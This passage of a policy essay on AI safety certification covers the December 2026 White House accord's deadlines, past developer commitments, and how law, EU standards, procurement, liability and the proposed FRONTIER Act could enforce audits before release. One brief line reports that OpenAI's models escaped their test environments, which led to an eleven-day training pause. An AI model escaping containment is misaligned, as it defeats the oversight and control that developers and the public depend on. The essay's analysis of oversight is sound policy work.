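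The administration's AI task force began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates, which Stan lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
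|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance |

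The companies have set no date for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, ask for a report by the following November, and still meet the deadline. The published commitments also don't set the audit's scope, so the auditor might examine every training run or only one test environment.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. The auditor is due a month before the company must have minimum standards for its controls, so the auditor may start with nothing definite to check the controls against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. Unless the auditor works unusually fast, the committee will have only the company's own account to review.

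Still, the deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises be precise, suited to each company, and publicly verifiable. In early January, anyone will be able to ask each signatory to name its auditor and show its timetable. But a phrase like "robust internal controls" is hardly more precise than the 2023 wording, and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, has the same duties as OpenAI. The published terms also don't require a company to release its auditor's findings, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

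The December meeting may have made the pledges harder to ignore. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites a Semafor report that called the accord nonbinding but said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". A company that misses a deadline will have to explain itself to officials who attended, and few developers would want to antagonize the federal government, which is also a customer.

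### Supporters and critics of the accord

Supporters see the accord as a quick start that leaves developers room to innovate. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that room to innovate matters for safety work as well as new capabilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left questions unanswered. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

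Zuckerberg defended the accord more modestly, as a start that the whole industry could accept. This is a fair point, because he and Huang had opposed the earlier federal plan, and their companies have now promised to hire auditors. If only the companies already keen on outside scrutiny had signed, they would have been exposed to competition from rivals that had not.

Critics doubt that the companies will police themselves well. Even Musk, who signed, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete would reduce the harm to the public.

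Musk's description is a little unfair, since the text calls for an independent auditor. But each company will choose its own auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that an audit would not stop incidents like the recent ones, and asked who would punish a company that broke the principles. He also said that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially as calls for regulation grow. He is probably right on both counts. A signatory that refused to hire an auditor would invite the regulation it hopes to avoid, but it might attract little attention if it hired an undemanding one.

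Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had worked with outside evaluators for years. The accord is more likely to change the behavior of signatories that had done less, although they may also choose the easiest audit they can find.

### Which commitments restrained a developer

The episodes differ a good deal in how far they made a developer change its plans:

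| Episode | What the developer did | Evidence of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Published evidence for about half the criteria on average | None, because the scores don't cover delays or what companies would have done anyway |
| Seoul commitments | Most leading developers published frameworks | Little, since no company has publicly cited its Seoul promise as the reason for abandoning a model |
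| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards | Modest, though Anthropic relaxed part of the requirement first |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Replaced its promise to pause | The limit gave way before it had stopped a model |
| OpenAI's pauses | Stopped some training and halted a rollout | Strong, but without any outside standard |
| Anthropic's Mythos | Limited access to selected partners | Strong, but again by the company's own choice |
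| White House accord | Agreed to hire auditors and set internal standards | None yet |

Claude Opus 4 is the closest of these cases to certification, because Anthropic wrote the requirements for that kind of model before building it. Those requirements probably led Anthropic to add safeguards sooner than it otherwise would have. An outside certifier could have enforced them without letting Anthropic narrow them a week before the release.

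OpenAI's pauses are better evidence that a frontier developer can stop under commercial pressure. The company had close rivals and wanted new investment, and it still halted its most advanced training for eleven days without a promise that anyone else would do the same. But it did so after its models had escaped their test environments, when the danger was obvious and its reputation was already suffering. A certifier would usually have to ask for a delay before anything had gone wrong, based on a test result that the developer might dispute.

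The accord could provide a better test in 2027. If an auditor reports that a signatory's controls don't work, and the company delays a model's release until it has fixed them, the accord will have restrained the company. Outsiders can recognise such a case only if the company or the auditor publishes the finding and the original release date.

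## How law, procurement and liability can give certificates force

A private standard becomes binding when someone outside the standards committee can penalize a company for ignoring it. Legislators, government buyers, insurers and judges can do this. In the earlier example of a frontier developer with a close rival, waiting six weeks for a certificate cost $750 million more than it was worth. The developer would choose to wait only if outside pressure made up that difference.

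### Laws that refer to a standard

Legislators often turn a private standard into law by citing it. The electrical code at issue in *Allied Tube* became law in many places this way. Federal workplace-safety rules go further and bar employers from using certain electrical equipment unless a recognised laboratory, such as UL Solutions, has certified it.

If a law required a certificate before release, a developer would face a penalty for releasing without one. A fine of $1 million a day would add only $42 million over six weeks, far less than the missing $750 million. A court order or the threat of prison would probably work better, because a company can't budget for them.

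The law would also bind the rival, which may matter more. In the earlier example with two developers, each came out $60 million ahead if both waited. If a six-week head start were worth only $40 million, a developer that expected its rival to obey the law would wait even without a fine. If the head start were worth $500 million, the fine would have to exceed $440 million to make the developer wait.

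California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises binding without citing any standard. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised not to release a model without a certificate, doing so would break the law. But the developer could first remove the promise, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic has used this kind of freedom, narrowing its security requirement about a week before it released Claude Opus 4.

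### Europe's presumption of compliance

The EU uses standards less directly. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that supports a law. The finished text becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and regulators then presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. A company that sells software for screening job applicants could use another method, but it would have to show that the method met the law's requirements.

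A company benefits from the presumption if it follows the standard, whether or not it holds a certificate. This makes waiting more attractive because it reduces the chance of a fine or a long dispute with a regulator.

The AI standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Their quality management standard came out in July 2026. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement gives companies more time to prepare and delays protection for people affected by the systems.

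Frontier models come under a separate part of the AI Act. Until a harmonised standard exists, their developers can use a July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue and order them to withdraw a model. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Such a company would wait if releasing early raised its chance of that fine by about 37 percentage points or more.

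### Government buyers and insurers

A government can require certificates from its suppliers without regulating anyone else. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a cybersecurity programme that requires some contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor before they can win a contract.

The effect on a frontier developer depends on how much business it would lose by releasing without a certificate, and for how long. Suppose federal contracts bring it $1 billion in profit a year. If agencies only postpone their purchases until the certificate arrives six weeks later, releasing without it costs the developer about $115 million, and it still releases, but it waits if it would lose the contracts for the whole year.

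Government buyers can demand safety certificates, but they can also punish a developer for its safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Insurers could likewise make a certificate a condition of cover, but they have too little money at stake in frontier developers to offer much of a discount. A law requiring frontier developers to have insurance would give insurers much more influence, because a developer that couldn't satisfy any of them would have to stop operating. Legislators would then have to decide how much cover to require, since no insurer could pay for the worst disasters.

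### Judges and legal protection

A court can use a private standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care, even if no law mentions the standard. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital could show that the developer released the model without a test that the industry's own standard required, and the jury could treat this as evidence of carelessness. The developer could also use a certificate as evidence of care, but it might still lose.

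A company can be negligent even if it follows its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have warned their crews. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers that agreed on a lenient standard could therefore all be negligent even while following it.

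Lawsuits make waiting more attractive by increasing the share of other people's losses that the developer expects to pay. In the frontier example, waiting avoids an expected $1 billion of harm to others. Each additional tenth of that harm the developer expects to pay for makes waiting worth $100 million more to it. But victims have to trace the harm to the model and prove that the missing test would have prevented it, so developers may reasonably expect to pay only a small share.

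Legislators could also protect certified companies from some lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI. Developers of certified models could have used the certification as a defence against claims for injury or property damage.

Such protection can make a certificate very valuable. Suppose that even after testing, the frontier model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and courts would make the developer pay a tenth. Full protection would save the developer an expected $200 million. But victims would lose the same amount in compensation, and once certified, the developer would have less reason to fix dangers that the certifier had missed. Legal protection is therefore sensible only if the certifier is strict, and it would give developers even more reason to look for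 a lenient one.

### What FINRA has that a private AI body would lack

FINRA, on which Hassabis modelled his proposed AI body, shows how much legal backing an industry-run organisation may need. It is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees. Congress authorised such bodies in 1938, and federal law now generally requires a firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so expulsion puts most firms out of that business.

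FINRA can also fine its members. In June 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then, and also ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Despite the fine and the bad publicity, Robinhood was able to raise money by going public the following month.

FINRA members must get its approval before making a major change to their business, which is the closest parallel to certification before release. A firm that wants to start a risky new line of trading has to wait, but so do competitors that want to make the same change, and none of them can avoid the wait by resigning from FINRA.

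The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's new rules before they take effect, can change existing ones and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. It can also penalise FINRA for failing to enforce the rules. Members who wanted a weaker rule would have to persuade the SEC as well as FINRA.

An industry-run AI body could copy some of this by contract. Its members could agree to submit models for testing and pay fines if they broke the rules. But without a law behind it, the body would lack:

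- Compulsory membership, so a developer could resign when a test went badly.
- Expulsion that keeps a company out of the market, so an expelled developer could go on selling its model.
- A public supervisor to approve rules, hear appeals and intervene if enforcement became lax.
- The protection from some antitrust claims that courts have given securities exchanges because the SEC oversees their rules.

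The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have had all these weaknesses, because its founders reportedly intended to launch it without government oversight. A developer that refused a six-week delay would have risked only its membership, its reputation and whatever fine it had agreed to pay.

Legal backing also brings limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised. A private AI body with legal power to block models would probably face the same challenge, so Congress would have to give a public agency the final decision.

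Compulsory membership also does not guarantee good supervision. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran an enormous fraud through the firm's investment-advice business, which FINRA did not regulate. An AI body that examined only public releases could likewise miss what a developer did with its models internally.

### The American proposals compared

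In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a system closer to aircraft certification than to FINRA. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

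In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) with Democratic support. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that he drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Anthropic circulated a rival bill in Congress that autumn, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October.

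| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who can stop a release | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department sets minimum rules, and verifiers propose their own tests | The developer hires a verifier that Commerce has licensed | The Secretary of Commerce | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | House bill, not enacted |
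| Anthropic's October draft | No government standard for evaluators or models | The developer pays an evaluator that certifies itself | A federal court, if Commerce asks | A court order, with no fines mentioned in press accounts | Draft, with changes promised |
| Amodei's June proposal | The government, at least for private evaluators | A government agency tests, or the developer engages an authorised evaluator | The government | Fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations | Proposal only |
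| California's SB 53 | Each developer writes its own framework | No independent audit required | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| California's SB 813, early version | Private certifiers, with the attorney general's approval | The developer applies to an approved certifier | Nobody, though a certifier could withdraw its certificate | Loss of the certificate and the legal defence | Apparently never became law |

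The fines in Amodei's row come from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the legislative framework that the company published with his essay. Revenue-linked fines are better suited to the largest developers than fixed fines are. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a fine of a little over 1% of annual revenue would cover the missing $750 million.

Anthropic's October draft was much weaker than its June framework. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined by the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in SB 53, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer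 and its users. Critics quoted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The evidence from Gujarat supports him, although the draft did forbid tying auditors' pay to the result. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

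Letting officials act first and judges review the decision soon afterwards would protect the public better than waiting for a court to rule, because a dangerous model could do a lot of damage while lawyers argued. There is still a reasonable case for involving a court. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has good reason to fear that officials might use a safety law against a company they disliked.

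### How the FRONTIER Act would affect a release

The FRONTIER Act would place its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models it used only internally. The verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

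Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March, and on 20 February its verifier reports that the safeguards are inadequate. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether that response is adequate. The developer must send the verifier's opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the report. It could still release the model on 1 March, before replying to the verifier, because the bill doesn't make a favourable assessment a condition of release. It would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day if the release broke its own framework.

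If the verifier instead finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The developer can ask for a quick hearing and challenge a final order in court, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

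Defying such an order for six weeks could cost a developer daily fines totalling $420 million. This is slightly less than the $440 million needed to deter a developer that values its head start at $500 million. But a court could also order the company to comply, and anyone who wilfully broke the emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years, a risk few executives would accept.

The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It might approve a model with a real chance of causing a disaster if it expected that model to greatly speed up medical research. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about this, and a developer could choose the more optimistic verifier.

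The bill offers some protection against this. Commerce would license only verifiers independent of the AI industry. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately safe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. Commerce could also order a second assessment to check the first, much as the engineers in Gujarat rechecked auditors' readings.

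But a verifier would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. This protection might encourage more organisations to become verifiers, but a careless verifier would have little to fear apart from losing its licence.

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from requiring developers to get certified against catastrophic risks. States could still set conditions on their own agencies' purchases, so California could refuse to buy uncertified models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws. This objection has force because if Commerce wrote weak rules, the states couldn't replace them with stronger ones.

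Congress might not pass the FRONTIER Act soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who would control the government's testers

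CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission includes promoting American business. In June 2025 the department dropped the word "safety" from the centre's name and also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An agency with that job may find it awkward to declare a leading American model too dangerous to sell.

The Great American AI Act would have strengthened CAISI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, moved it out of NIST and put it in charge of the private verifiers. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed its director. The FRONTIER Act assigns oversight of verifiers to a new under secretary, whom the Secretary would also appoint.

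Political control could lead a Secretary to block a company's model because the company had annoyed the president, or to ignore a verifier's warning about a company the president favored. The FRONTIER Act deals mainly with the first danger. The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order and notify Congress within three days of any emergency order, and the developer can go to court. But a verifier's warning doesn't oblige the Secretary to act, and the bill doesn't require a report to Congress when the Secretary decides against an order. State attorneys general could opt in to receive such warnings, but they couldn't suspend the model themselves.

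Congress could reduce this problem by giving the head of the testing centre a fixed term and requiring the Secretary to explain publicly, with secrets removed, any decision not to act on a warning. A determined president might remove the head despite the fixed term, but the public would at least learn from the explanation that a verifier had objected.

### Objections to compulsion

Compulsory rules may arrive too late and then go out of date. If the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to write the main rules. If it licensed the first verifier at the end of 2027, existing developers could wait until the end of 2028 to hire one. Amodei similarly complains that legislation can take several years, during which AI changes completely.

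Supporters can reply that Congress doesn't have to write the tests into the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would review its requirements every year, and verifiers would have to keep their methods up to date or lose their licences. Starting with disclosure can also help. SB 53 requires developers to publish evidence that could inform later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a first step.

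Opponents also fear that the rules would protect the leading companies. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds address much of this concern. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would not have to hire a licensed verifier, and might never train a model large enough for the Act to cover.

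High thresholds create a different problem, because a small company may eventually train a dangerous model cheaply enough to fall below them. Anthropic (2026) suggests in its full framework that regulators may need a threshold based on what models can do. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model.

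The government may also lack the skill to judge models or the people who test them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem. The $100 million a year proposed for CAISI is about what Anthropic earned every thirteen hours in the third quarter, so the centre would struggle to match developers' salaries and computing power. Private verifiers could supply some of the expertise, but officials would still need enough of their own to recognise a bad verifier. This seems a good reason to begin with requirements that are easy to check, such as protecting model weights and reporting failed safeguards. It is a weaker reason to keep every requirement voluntary, because customers and insurers have even less access to the models than the government would.

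Finally, American developers might wait while foreign ones moved ahead. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. A law could cover foreign developers that sell access to their models in the United States, but it would do little about those that stayed out of the American market or published their weights for anyone to download.

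A short compulsory delay would be acceptable if the United States had a long lead, but much harder to defend if a rival were close behind. Similar rules abroad would help. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that several measures, including safety frameworks and risk assessments, already appear in both American and foreign laws. Governments would still have to agree on when a failed assessment should stop a release.
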